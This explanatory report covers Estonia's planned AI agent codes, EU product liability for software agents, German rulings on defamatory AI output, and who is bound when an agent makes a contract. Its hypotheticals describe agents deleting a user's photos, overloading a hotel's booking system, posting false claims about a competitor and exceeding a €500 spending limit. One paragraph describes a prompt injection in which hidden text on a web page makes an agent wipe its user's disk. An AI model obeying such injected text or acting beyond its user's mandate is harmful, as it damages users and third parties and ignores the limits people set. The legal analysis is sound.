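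The original plan would have let both people and companies register agents, and one person could have registered several. In October, Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported that only individuals would now be able to register, with one agent each, and that the government would see how this worked before going further.

Excluding companies is the bigger limitation. The work Michal described in June, such as compiling reports and preparing declarations, is largely office work. A firm that uses agents for its bookkeeping could not register one in its own name. Companies are also likely to run agents on a larger scale than individuals, and so to cause more damage with them.

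How much the limit matters to individuals depends on whether the code identifies a person or a particular program. In the design that Ilves described in August, the code is a second identity for the person, which any number of programs can use. He cites Taavi Kotka, another former chief information officer, who pointed out that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a single day. One code per person is a sensible simplification under that design. If the limit means one *agent* per person, as Daily Baltic put it, the register will be out of date whenever somebody switches to a different program.

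The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). It would amend the Public Information Act, which covers access to official information and the state's databases. Later that month the cabinet approved a separate bill to amend the same Act, concerning a "data tracker" that shows people which state bodies have looked at their data. As of early December 2026, cabinet approval is the latest reported step for the agent bill. It still has to pass three readings in parliament, and little time remains because an election is due in March 2027 and unfinished bills lapse when a parliament's term ends.

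### How would the code work?

Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal identification code, the *isikukood*. State registers, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under it, so their computer systems use the same number when they exchange data about a person. The number is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists. A thief can't log in or sign with the number alone, because both require a PIN and either an ID card or a phone-based equivalent (Mobile-ID or Smart-ID).

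Estonians also use these codes to act for one another. When an accountant files a company's taxes, she logs in as herself, and the tax board's system checks that the company has authorised her. Ilves calls such an authorisation a mandate. It records who gives the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends, and in many cases the giver signs it digitally. Mandates can be precise. Ilves counted more than 191 separate permissions he could give for tax and customs reporting alone.

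A mandate needs a code on both sides, and a program has no code. If a woman asks a program to do the accountant's work, it has to log in as her, and the tax board's records will show that she did everything herself. With an agent code, a tax return might go like this:

1. She requests a second code. It has the same format as her own but comes from a different series, probably one beginning with 9, so that other systems can recognise it as a machine's.
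2. A separate register links the new code to her.
3. She gives the code a mandate to prepare her tax return, but not to submit it, until the end of April.
4. Her agent contacts the tax board under the new code.
5. The tax board's system looks up whose code it is and what the mandate allows. It lets the agent fill in the return but would block an attempt to submit it.
6. She checks the return, signs it with her ID card and submits it.

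The published descriptions of the bill cover the first two steps, the code and the register. The remaining steps depend largely on what the receiving service can check. The 2017 robot-agent proposal would have put more information in the register, including a machine's spending limit, which a seller could have looked up.

Another state project concerns the public services that deal with agents. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes the project, which began in May 2026, has a budget of 1 million euros and will run until April 2028. The project's staff want to define how a public service can establish whom an agent represents and what the agent may do, and will then test their solution on one complete service. They are also examining which existing tools they can use, such as Pääsuke, which connected services already use to check who may represent a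 person or company.

The agency distinguishes between permission to see information, permission to act, and a person's own approval or signature. An agent that may read a woman's building plans should not automatically be able to apply for a permit to change them. If the application needs her signature, she must still sign it even if she allowed the agent to prepare it. The agency also wants people to be able to stop any further action under a permission by withdrawing it.

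The project is about public services. A private business might get much less from the code, since Daily Baltic describes a register that lets *authorities* check whom an agent is acting for. This is awkward for Vahtras, who used shopping as one example of the risks that she argued show why the state must regulate agents. She pointed out that agents look for cheap flights, choose a seat and pay with the user's card details. But a foreign airline has no obvious reason to ask for an Estonian agent code, and the agent will need the card details with or without a code.

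### What would a register entry prove?

Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had all criticised the bill by 19 October, according to Деловые ведомости. The most detailed published criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared. It warned that adopting the draft as it stood could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it.

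No ministry approved the draft bill by the deadline. The only government body to approve it was the State Chancellery, which serves the government and the prime minister. This is weak evidence that the ministries opposed the bill, because they had only 12 days to respond and most had said nothing in public.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told the public broadcaster ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. He thinks an agent also needs strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as secure as an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. He warned that the whole system could become less secure if people gave broad authority to agents that were less secure than that.

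His objection follows from Ilves's description of the personal code as an address. Anyone can write an address on a letter. If the tax board receives a message with a woman's agent code on it, the code does not show whether her agent or a thief's program sent it. Her agent therefore needs secret keys of its own, like those on her ID card. The more she allows the agent to do, the more a thief gains by stealing its keys, and a thief who could not break her ID card's security might find the agent's much easier to break. The stakes are high because each year Estonians give more than 100 million digital signatures and log in with their electronic identities almost 500 million times.

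People already give agents their passwords and card details, which is hardly safer, as supporters of the bill could point out. This is a reason to give agents secure keys and narrow permissions, but a register alone provides neither.

Vahtras said that the codes would help people to distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. This answers the claim that Estonia is creating a new kind of person, but not Ansper's point about security. The aim is also more modest than the one reported when the cabinet approved the bill. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) said that the code was also supposed to ensure that an agent's actions are safe and controlled, and that supporters call the plan a bold step and critics a PR stunt. Some confusion about whose code it is has lasted.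 The Lithuanian news site 15min's *Estijos vyriausybė pritarė planams suteikti specialius kodus DI agentams* still described the bill as creating unique codes for AI agents.

Even the modest aim depends on people using the code honestly. Someone in a hurry can let an agent log in with her identity, and the records will then show a human. She could also do something herself under the agent's code and blame the software afterwards.

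Estonia's data protection regulator has questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. It is a good question, because a dispute about an agent can depend on several different facts.

| What the parties may need to establish | What would establish it | Is the register entry enough? |
|---|---|---|
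| Whose code the agent used | The link between the code and a person | Yes |
| Whether the message came from that person's agent | Secure keys | No |
| Whether the agent was allowed to do this | A mandate with clear limits | No |
| Whether the person approved this particular step | A confirmation or signature | No |
| Which program acted, and who built it | A record of the program and its provider | No, if several programs share a code |

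The third and fourth rows concern who authorised the action, which Teige calls the harder question. Suppose the woman's agent applies for a building permit that she never wanted. The register would show that the code is hers, and she probably would not deny it. The dispute would be about what she had told the agent to do, and to settle it a court would need the mandate and the agent's logs.

Kratt Nation, a paper by an Estonian working group, argues that an agent's limits belong in the systems that receive its actions, according to ComplexDiscovery's summary. A bank, for example, could refuse any payment above 400 euros that arrives under an agent code. The limit would hold even if the agent misunderstood its instructions or a thief had taken it over, and the bank would have its own record of what the agent had tried to do. This would address much of the criticism, but it requires work by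 every bank and public body that accepts agents. The state's own project on receiving systems will not finish until 2028, so parliament could easily create the register before most services can make good use of it.

### Would the code settle who pays?

The agent code resembles a car's number plate. If a car damages a garden wall, the wall's owner can use the plate to find out whose car it was, but relies on strict liability and compulsory insurance to get the repair paid for. The descriptions of the agent code bill mention a number and a register, but no liability rule, compulsory insurance or compensation fund.

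The choice of statute also suggests that the bill does not change who is a person or who pays for damage. Estonia's rules on both are in other Acts, and Teige mentions only the Public Information Act. A clause on responsibility could still change them, if the bill contains one or parliament adds one. Without such a clause, the ordinary rules would continue to apply to the person behind the code.

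In the guesthouse case, the code would help only if the agent had included the code in its requests and the guesthouse could look it up. The guesthouse would then know whom to write to about the flood of requests, if it didn't already. But the traveller could still argue that she was not at fault. Whether the code affects who is bound by a booking is a separate question of contract law.

Ansper's worry about security would also become a legal problem. If thieves could easily use other people's agent codes, a traveller whose agent caused the damage could falsely say that somebody had stolen her code, and an innocent person could face a claim for something a stranger's program did. Strong authentication would make both less likely.

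Good records can help after something has gone wrong. The data tracker has already helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to the justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, in Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). An agent code could similarly give investigators a person to start from when they would otherwise have only an internet address.

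However, the code would lead victims to the user. If the guesthouse can find the traveller in a register but cannot find out which program she used, it will probably claim against her first, even if the provider carelessly left out a limit on repeated requests. She would then have to bring the provider into the dispute herself. The Estonian Information System Authority plans to identify what services need to know about agents and "the organisations or people responsible for them". If that included the provider's name, a victim would know of both parties who might have to pay.

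## Who pays today when a software agent causes damage?

If a defective software agent injures someone, damages their private property or destroys their private files, the company that developed it has to pay, even if the company wasn't careless. This is the main effect on AI of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive. For most other losses, victims have to rely on national law, which usually compensates them only if somebody was at fault.

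### When do the new rules start?

The new rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the law. The 1985 rules still govern products that were on the market before that date. (Read literally, this leaves out a product launched on 9 December itself. Austria's draft law avoids the problem by covering anything launched after 8 December, as Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports.)

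An agent's launch date can be hard to determine because providers keep changing their software. Under the directive, a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied at the moment of the change, even if the change comes from an update or the system's own learning. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger or changes its nature. If an agent that could only search for flights gains the ability to pay for them in January 2027, that change would probably bring it under the new rules, whereas a faster search would not.

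Directives take effect through national laws, and member states had to have theirs in force by 9 December. Germany's parliament passed a new Product Liability Act on 8 October, and it appeared in the federal law gazette on 27 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as Germany's first comprehensive revision of product liability law since 1989. Austria is late. Consultation on a ministry draft ended on 12 November, and by 4 December Januschewsky had found no government bill before parliament. Estonia's product liability rules are in its Law of Obligations Act, so Estonian victims can use the new rules only once parliament has written them into national law.

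A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a court in a country that has not written the directive into national law on time would apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. The victim might also have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

### Who is the manufacturer of an agent?

Under the old directive, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive classifies it as one, whether people install it or use it over the internet by subscription. The travel-booking agent is clearly a product, although it probably fell outside the European Parliament's 2017 idea of a smart robot because it has no body.

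Anyone who develops software counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's software under its own name. Suppose a small software firm builds a booking agent on a large AI company's model, and a travel company offers the agent under its own brand. The software firm and the travel company are both manufacturers of the agent. The AI company made a component, so it is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The victim can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

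Using an agent does not make someone a manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser is liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules, not as a manufacturer. A business that builds an agent for its own use does count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. So does someone who substantially modifies another company's agent without that company's consent and then supplies the result.

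If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product is liable. A shop becomes liable if it cannot name its own supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month, and the same can apply to an online marketplace. These rules suit physical goods better than software, because a consumer who subscribes directly to a foreign provider's agent may have no importer, warehouse or shop to sue, only the foreign provider.

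The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software. Software that costs nothing can still be commercial, for example if users provide personal data in exchange and the supplier uses it for advertising.

### What makes an agent defective?

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it, including misuse through ordinary inattention, so a provider should expect users to give an agent vague and careless instructions. Courts must also consider the product's ability to learn after its launch and the effect of other products used with it. A warning that the agent can make mistakes does not make an unsafe agent safe.

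The European Parliament and Council also addressed the worry that had led to the idea of electronic personality, that nobody would be liable for unpredictable behaviour. They wrote in a recital that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Recitals guide judges but are not binding, and the victim must still establish a defect. Even so, a provider will find it hard to argue that its agent was too autonomous for anyone to be responsible.

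It is less clear how good an agent has to be. Every agent makes some mistakes, and the public cannot reasonably expect none. A court could ask whether an acceptable agent would have made the particular mistake. It could also look at the design and ask, for example, why the agent could permanently delete files without checking with the user. Looking at the design seems more useful, since a missing safeguard is easier to demonstrate than the reason for a single bad decision. The existence of a better agent does not by itself prove a defect. Nicolas expects that only the first judgments will show when software errors lead to compensation.

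Manufacturers could once escape liability by showing that a defect had probably arisen after the product left their hands. They can no longer do so if the defect comes from software or updates under their control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A provider that can update an agent remotely has control over it. If an update in March makes the agent unsafe, the provider cannot escape liability by arguing that it was safe when the customer subscribed in January. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a provider that leaves a dangerous security hole open may have to pay for the resulting damage.

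An agent's provider can be liable for damage caused by prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. Suppose a hidden line on a hotel's website makes an agent wipe its user's disk. The attacker has done wrong but will probably never be found. If the weakness that allowed the attack made the agent less safe than the public may expect, the attacker's part in the damage does not reduce what the provider owes.

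### How can a victim prove it?

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would often be impossible for someone who cannot see how the agent works, so the directive helps victims in two ways.

Once victims have presented enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, to the extent necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records and present technical material in an understandable form. The court must protect trade secrets.

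The other is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose.
- It does the same if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. A missing activity log can count, if the law requires one.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use is enough to presume a defect. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes.
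- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, because of technical complexity for instance, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The last presumption will probably matter most for AI. Victims have to argue that proof is too difficult, but they do not have to explain how the AI system works or why this makes proof difficult. The presumptions apply only to claims under the directive. The AI Liability Directive would have offered similar help in fault claims, but it was withdrawn, so a person who sues the *user* of an agent must rely on national rules of evidence. National law also decides whether a victim can obtain logs from a company that is not being sued.

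### What can the manufacturer argue?

The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, or that the defect resulted from obeying the law. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Estonia's taskforce highlighted this defence in 2019, when the defence seemed well suited to software that learns.

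The defence that a defect could not have been discovered given the knowledge of the time now looks weaker for agents, because the relevant period includes the time when the manufacturer controls the product. A provider that keeps updating its agent therefore has to keep up with what researchers and users discover about it. Some faults, such as deleting the wrong files and endlessly repeating a failed request, are also well known already. Countries may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

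Victims' carelessness can reduce their compensation, for example if they ignored an update that would have prevented the damage. But the provider cannot limit its liability to them in its terms of service, and national law cannot cap it. This is better for victims than Parliament's 2020 proposal, which included caps.

Victims have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's launch, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period.

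### Which losses are covered?

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury, and medically recognised harm to mental health | Yes |
| Damage to property used privately, or both privately and for work | Yes, except damage to the defective product itself |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
| Loss of files used only privately | Yes |
| Loss of files used for work, even partly | No |
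| Income lost because of an injury | Yes |
| Income lost without any injury or damage | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy, by itself | No |

Oddly, the rules are stricter for files than for devices. If an agent destroys a freelance designer's laptop and everything on it, she can claim for the laptop if she used it partly for personal purposes, but not for any files she used even partly for work. The European Parliament and Council excluded those files to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

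Only human beings have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. A company whose warehouse burns down because of a defective agent gets nothing under the directive. Under the new rules, victims no longer have to bear the first 500 euros of property damage themselves.

### What does national law add?

The directive leaves other national grounds for liability in place, so a victim can still sue a careless user or provider. A user might be careless by giving an agent far more access than the task needs, or by ignoring signs that something is going wrong.

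In 1968, in a case about a contaminated chicken vaccine, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that the manufacturer of a defective product had to prove that it was not at fault. This rule also protects property used only for business, which the directive excludes. If a defective agent ruins a factory's machine, the factory may therefore have a good claim in Germany.

Strict liability for dangerous things helps victims less. An Estonian court would probably not treat a booking program as a major source of danger, and Germany limits strict liability to things listed in its statutes. French law is broader because it makes people strictly liable for things in their keeping, but it is unclear whether software counts as such a thing and who "keeps" a program that runs on its provider's computers. Strict liability is easier to establish when an agent controls a machine already subject to it,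 such as a car.

**Should the law treat an agent like an employee?** If a firm replaces a clerk with an agent, people the agent harms may lose the vicarious liability claim they would have had against the firm if the clerk had harmed them. The Expert Group proposes keeping the firm liable on the same terms. This is fair, since the firm still benefits from the work and should not be able to reduce its liability by buying software.

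The comparison between agents and employees is imperfect because an employer can train a clerk and give detailed instructions, while the provider determines much of how an agent behaves. In Germany, treating agents like employees might achieve little, because an employer there can escape vicarious liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee properly. A firm could try to prove the same about its choice of agent. The comparison also fits consumers poorly, since a woman using an agent to book her own trip is not running a business with staff. Victims cannot count on vicarious liability until a legislature or a high court extends it to software.

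### Case 1: an agent deletes a consumer's photographs

Suppose a man asks an agent to remove duplicate pictures from his laptop, and it permanently deletes 14 years of family photographs, including the originals. The directive treats the agent as a product and its provider as the manufacturer, and it covers the loss of private files.

He would have a strong case that the agent was defective. Deleting originals when asked to delete duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction, and the public can reasonably expect an agent to ask before doing something irreversible. The provider's best argument would be that he caused the loss himself, for instance by telling the agent to delete everything in the folder. The provider could also point out that he had no back-up, which could reduce his compensation if the court considered that careless.

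The provider should therefore have to compensate him, but perhaps not by much. If he pays a data recovery firm 900 euros to restore the pictures, he can claim that amount. If he can download them again free of charge, he has no financial loss. If they are permanently lost, he may get less than a recovery would have cost, because family photographs have no market price. The directive covers distress only as far as national law does, and Germany's Civil Code mostly limits compensation for distress to cases of harm to a person's body, health, freedom or sexual self-determination.

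### Case 2: an agent costs a business €50,000

Suppose a traveller's software agent sends so many requests to a hotel company's booking system on a holiday weekend that the system stops working. The company loses 50,000 euros in reservations, but its equipment and data are unharmed.

The claimant cannot use the directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. (A sole trader who owned the hotel could not use it either, because the loss would still be purely financial.) The company has to find somebody who was at fault. The traveller was probably not careless, but the provider may have been, since it set no limit on repeated requests.

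Whether the provider's carelessness is enough depends on the country:

- **France:** The general rule on fault covers financial loss. The company should recover the 50,000 euros if it proves that the provider was careless and that this caused the loss.
- **Estonia:** Interfering with someone's business can be unlawful. If the court accepts that the flood of requests did so, the provider has to pay unless it proves that it was not at fault.
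- **Germany:** The company will probably bear the loss itself. German law generally does not compensate careless financial harm unless the defendant has violated a protected right, such as property, or broken a law meant to protect the victim.

In a strict ruling from 1958, Germany's Federal Court of Justice denied a factory compensation for lost production after a construction firm cut a power cable and brought the factory to a standstill. The hotel company could argue that the agent interfered with its property by making its servers unusable, but it could not be sure of winning. The result would be much the same if a human assistant had carelessly overloaded the system, so any lack of compensation would not be due to the agent's autonomy.

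If the company had bought the agent itself, it could claim against the provider for breach of contract, and such a claim normally covers financial loss. But the provider's terms might limit the amount, and the directive bans such limits only for claims made under it.

### Case 3: an agent defames someone

The directive does not cover damage to a person's reputation, so the victim has to rely on national law. German courts have begun to decide such cases, but the cases so far have involved AI systems that answer questions or display information rather than agents that carry out tasks.

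The most important ruling came from Munich Regional Court I on 28 May 2026. It concerned AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for a publishing house together with words such as "scam", the summary falsely said that the publisher and its subsidiary were "known for dubious business practices", according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. It also falsely claimed that the subsidiary lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money they had already paid and often changed its name. The publishers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February and then through its online form.

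LG München I issued an interim injunction against Google (*Endurteil v. 28.05.2026*, 2026). The court held Google directly liable because it treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than as search results. It also refused Google the protection that EU law gives to companies that merely store or transmit what others have written. If Google repeats the banned statements, it risks a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. The court rejected part of what the publishers had asked for.

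Google could point to a 2018 precedent that protected search engines because they have no contact with the people who write the pages they list and cannot investigate what those people claim. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the Munich judges found that this reason did not apply because Google could have compared its summary with the source pages without contacting anyone. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual.

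The theory had some precedent in Germany. In 2024 the regional court in Kiel held a business information website liable for a false notice that its software had produced about a company. In 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued an injunction against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok. These courts held companies responsible for software output they had chosen to publish, and did not need to treat the software as a person.

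The Munich ruling may not be final. Google told Xpert.Digital in June that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, according to *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). The court issued an injunction ordering Google to stop, but did not award the publishers any money. Under German law, a victim can get such an injunction without proving fault, while compensation usually requires both fault and a loss. The publishers' complaints would help them prove fault for the period after 2 February, but probably not before.

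The same reasoning can extend to an agent that acts for a user. Suppose a restaurant owner asks an agent to promote her business, and it posts a false story on her website about rats in a competitor's kitchen. She has published the story as her own, so the competitor can probably obtain a court order against her. To get compensation, the competitor would normally have to show that it had lost customers and that she should have checked the agent's post. The agent's provider did not publish the story, so its position is less clear than Google's.

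### Who is still left without compensation?

The new directive closes much of the liability gap that Parliament described in 2017, but some victims still cannot claim compensation under any rule. The clearest example is someone harmed when a careful user's agent makes a rare mistake but is not defective. Neither the user nor the provider is at fault, there is no defect for which the provider would be liable, and most software is not dangerous enough for strict liability. How often this happens will depend on how many mistakes courts accept before they call an agent defective.

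Free software creates another gap. If volunteers publish an agent outside any commercial activity and it wipes the disk of the person who downloaded it, there may be no manufacturer to claim against. The directive also helps little when an agent causes damage before its release, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. A victim would then have to rely mainly on fault-based liability. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive anyway, because it is a company.

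A victim may win a claim and still not be paid. The directive does not require providers to have insurance, and a small developer could easily go bankrupt after one serious accident. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money.

National parliaments could close several of these gaps without waiting for the EU. They cannot make the directive's rules stricter or more lenient, but they can impose liability on other grounds. The directive mentions national laws that make the operators of genetically modified organisms strictly liable. Estonia could adopt a similar rule for businesses that use software agents and extend it to purely financial loss.

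## Who is bound when a software agent makes a contract?

A software agent can cost its user money without damaging anything, by buying something the user did not want. Suppose a woman tells her agent to book a flight for at most €500, and it buys a €5,000 ticket. She cannot claim under the new Product Liability Directive, because her loss is purely financial. Whether she owes the airline €5,000 depends on whether the law treats the purchase as her own promise.

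### Whose will does a program declare?

A contract normally requires two matching declarations of will, an offer and an acceptance. A declaration of will is a statement or act by which people show that they want a legal result, such as buying a seat at a certain price. The law does not treat a program as having a will. If a software agent buys a traveller a seat on a flight she had never heard of, then on a very strict view nobody declared anything and there is no contract. Neither the airline nor the traveller could hold the other to the booking, so agents would be useless for shopping.

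Lawyers avoid this result by treating the orders as the traveller's own, because she had already chosen to let a program send them for her. It also helps that courts generally interpret a declaration as its recipient could reasonably understand it, whatever the sender had in mind. Since 2000, EU law has required member states to allow contracts by electronic means, but it does not settle whose declaration a program's message is.

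Germany's Federal Court of Justice answered this question in case X ZR 37/12, *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012). In September 2009 a man booked return flights for two people from Dresden to Larnaca on an airline's website. He gave his own name for the first passenger and typed "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") as the first name and surname of the second. The page warned that each name had to match the passenger's identity document and that customers could not change it after booking. The airline's system accepted the entry, sent a confirmation for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" and took €365.42 for both passengers. When the man phoned to give the second name, the airline refused to change the booking. He flew alone and sued for the second fare, plus the compensation that EU law gives passengers who are denied boarding.

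Two lower courts dismissed his claim. The Federal Court of Justice held that declarations come from the person or company that uses a computer system to communicate, not from the system. Their meaning therefore depends on how a human recipient could understand them in good faith, regardless of how the system would process them. A human at the airline would have realised that the customer wanted to name his companion later, and the customer could see from the warning that the airline did not offer this. They had not agreed on who would fly in the second seat, so there was no contract for it. The airline had to return €182.71, but the customer got no compensation for denied boarding because the second passenger never had a confirmed booking.

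The airline had not installed a check on names because of the cost. The judges still held the airline to what a human reader would have understood from the order, so a business cannot avoid an order's meaning by leaving software to read it.

The ruling applies less clearly to today's agents. The airline's system processed bookings by routine, and the judges described it as a means of communication. That description suits a program that passes on a decision better than one that makes it. But the judges also attributed the confirmation to the airline although no employee had looked at it, and a court could easily apply the same reasoning to an agent's order.

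### The ticket if the agent is a tool

Under the tool model, everything the agent sends counts as its user's declaration, so the traveller owes €5,000. Her limit was an instruction to her own software, which the airline never saw. This result makes sense because she chose the agent and could have given it a card with a €500 limit, while the airline could do nothing to prevent the error.

The traveller may still be able to cancel the contract for mistake. In 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let an online shop cancel the sale of a laptop it had sold for €245. The shop had set the price at €2,650, but its software had altered the figure on the way to the website. The traveller would argue that her case is the same, because she wanted to spend €500 and her software declared €5,000.

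The airline has a good argument that the two cases differ. The shop had decided on a price and its software changed it, whereas the traveller had never chosen a flight, and the airline received her agent's order exactly as the agent had composed it. On this view, the error lay in choosing the ticket, and German law does not normally let people cancel because they chose badly. It is unclear which comparison a court would accept. Even if the traveller won, she would have to compensate the airline for any loss it suffered by relying on the booking, such as turning away another passenger, unless it knew or should have known of the mistake.

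Estonian law is harder on her. Broadly, she could cancel only if the airline had caused or shared her mistake, or had kept quiet in bad faith about a mistake that it knew of or should have noticed. (The 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases is no use either, because it does not extend to airline tickets.)

### The ticket if the agent is a representative

Under the representative model, the agent is more like a colleague whom the traveller sends to buy the ticket. The colleague has authority to spend €500, so a purchase for €5,000 does not bind the traveller unless she approves it afterwards. The airline must also prove that the agent had authority, whereas the traveller would have to prove a mistake if the agent were treated as a tool.

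The airline might rely on apparent authority. If someone's behaviour lets others reasonably believe that a representative may act for them, the law can treat them as if they had given that permission. The traveller handed over a card that worked for €5,000, which looks like permission to spend it. However, German courts usually expect such behaviour to have lasted some time. In 2011, the Federal Court of Justice refused to hold a woman to the sale of bar equipment that her husband had offered through her eBay account without her knowledge. Carelessness with her password would not have been enough to bind her. The traveller's position is weaker because she gave the agent access on purpose, and weaker still if she has accepted its expensive purchases before.

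A buyer on eBay thinks he is dealing with the account holder, just as the airline probably thinks the traveller is booking for herself. The court in the eBay case still applied the rules on representatives by analogy, so those rules can matter even when the other party does not know that a representative is involved.

Authority is harder to trace when agents pass tasks to one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the law must be able to establish, for every act of an agent, whom the agent was acting for and whether it had authority, including authority passed on by another agent. If the traveller's agent leaves the payment to a second program without passing on the €500 limit, the second program may follow its instructions and still overspend.

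### What could the airline see?

The choice of model matters less than one might expect, because both take account of what the airline could see.

| What reaches the airline | Agent as a tool | Agent as a representative |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary order and a valid card | The contract binds her, unless she can cancel for mistake | It binds her only if the airline can show apparent authority |
| An order with a visible limit of €500 | It probably does not bind her, because a reasonable reader would take the limit as part of the order | It does not bind her unless she approves it |
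| An order at a price that is obviously an error | She has a better case for cancelling, and may owe the airline nothing | The airline cannot rely on authority it should have doubted |

An airline can seldom tell from the price alone that something is wrong with an order. Many people pay €5,000 for a business-class seat to Tokyo, though hardly anyone would knowingly pay that for an economy seat to Brussels. A spending limit sent with the order would be much clearer, and an Estonian digital mandate could provide one if the airline could check it.

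Software often takes the airline's orders without anyone there seeing them. Singapore's highest court dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The judges asked what the programmer on the winning side had known and intended. They found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and held that the trading platform should not have reversed the trades. The German ruling of 2012 may give a buyer more protection, because it asks what a human could have understood from the message, even if no human read it.

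### The UN's model law

The United Nations commission on international trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for states to copy into their own legislation, and has published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a human reviewing each step, whether or not its behaviour is predictable.

Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract merely because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, for example in the rules of a booking platform. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

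It can be unclear who "uses" an agent that runs on its provider's computers. UNCITRAL's guide attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The provider has considerable control over a booking agent, but the traveller set it to work and gets the flight, so the purchase is most likely hers.

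Article 7 would therefore attribute the €5,000 order to her, as the tool model does. National law would still determine whether she can cancel it for mistake. Article 7 also does not change the law on human representatives, so if a secretary uses the agent to book for her employer, the ordinary rules determine whether the employer has to pay.

Article 8 is optional, because some of the drafters thought a special rule on unexpected actions was unnecessary and might interfere with national law. Under it, the airline could not rely on the purchase if two conditions were met:

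1. The traveller could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The airline knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

If the airline received an ordinary order, the second condition fails and Article 8 does not release her. If the order showed the €500 limit, the second condition is probably met, but the first may not be. If the provider had told her that the agent sometimes exceeds its budget, the airline could argue that she should have expected the purchase, because the guide treats such information as relevant. It would be strange to let the airline profit from an order that it knew exceeded her instructions. She could still use other rules to get out of the contract, since Article 8 does not replace them.

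### Rules for consumers

The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts proposals for European legislation, has written rules that protect consumers more. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced their adoption on 15 April 2025. The 25 articles cover "digital assistants", AI applications that help consumers make contracts. The project team included Andrea Bertolini, who later wrote the European Parliament's study on AI liability.

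Article 6 is meant to prevent the unwanted purchase. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), suppliers must let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely. If the traveller had to confirm each purchase, she would see the €5,000 price and could refuse. This safeguard is simple and effective, but an agent that keeps asking for confirmation saves her less time.

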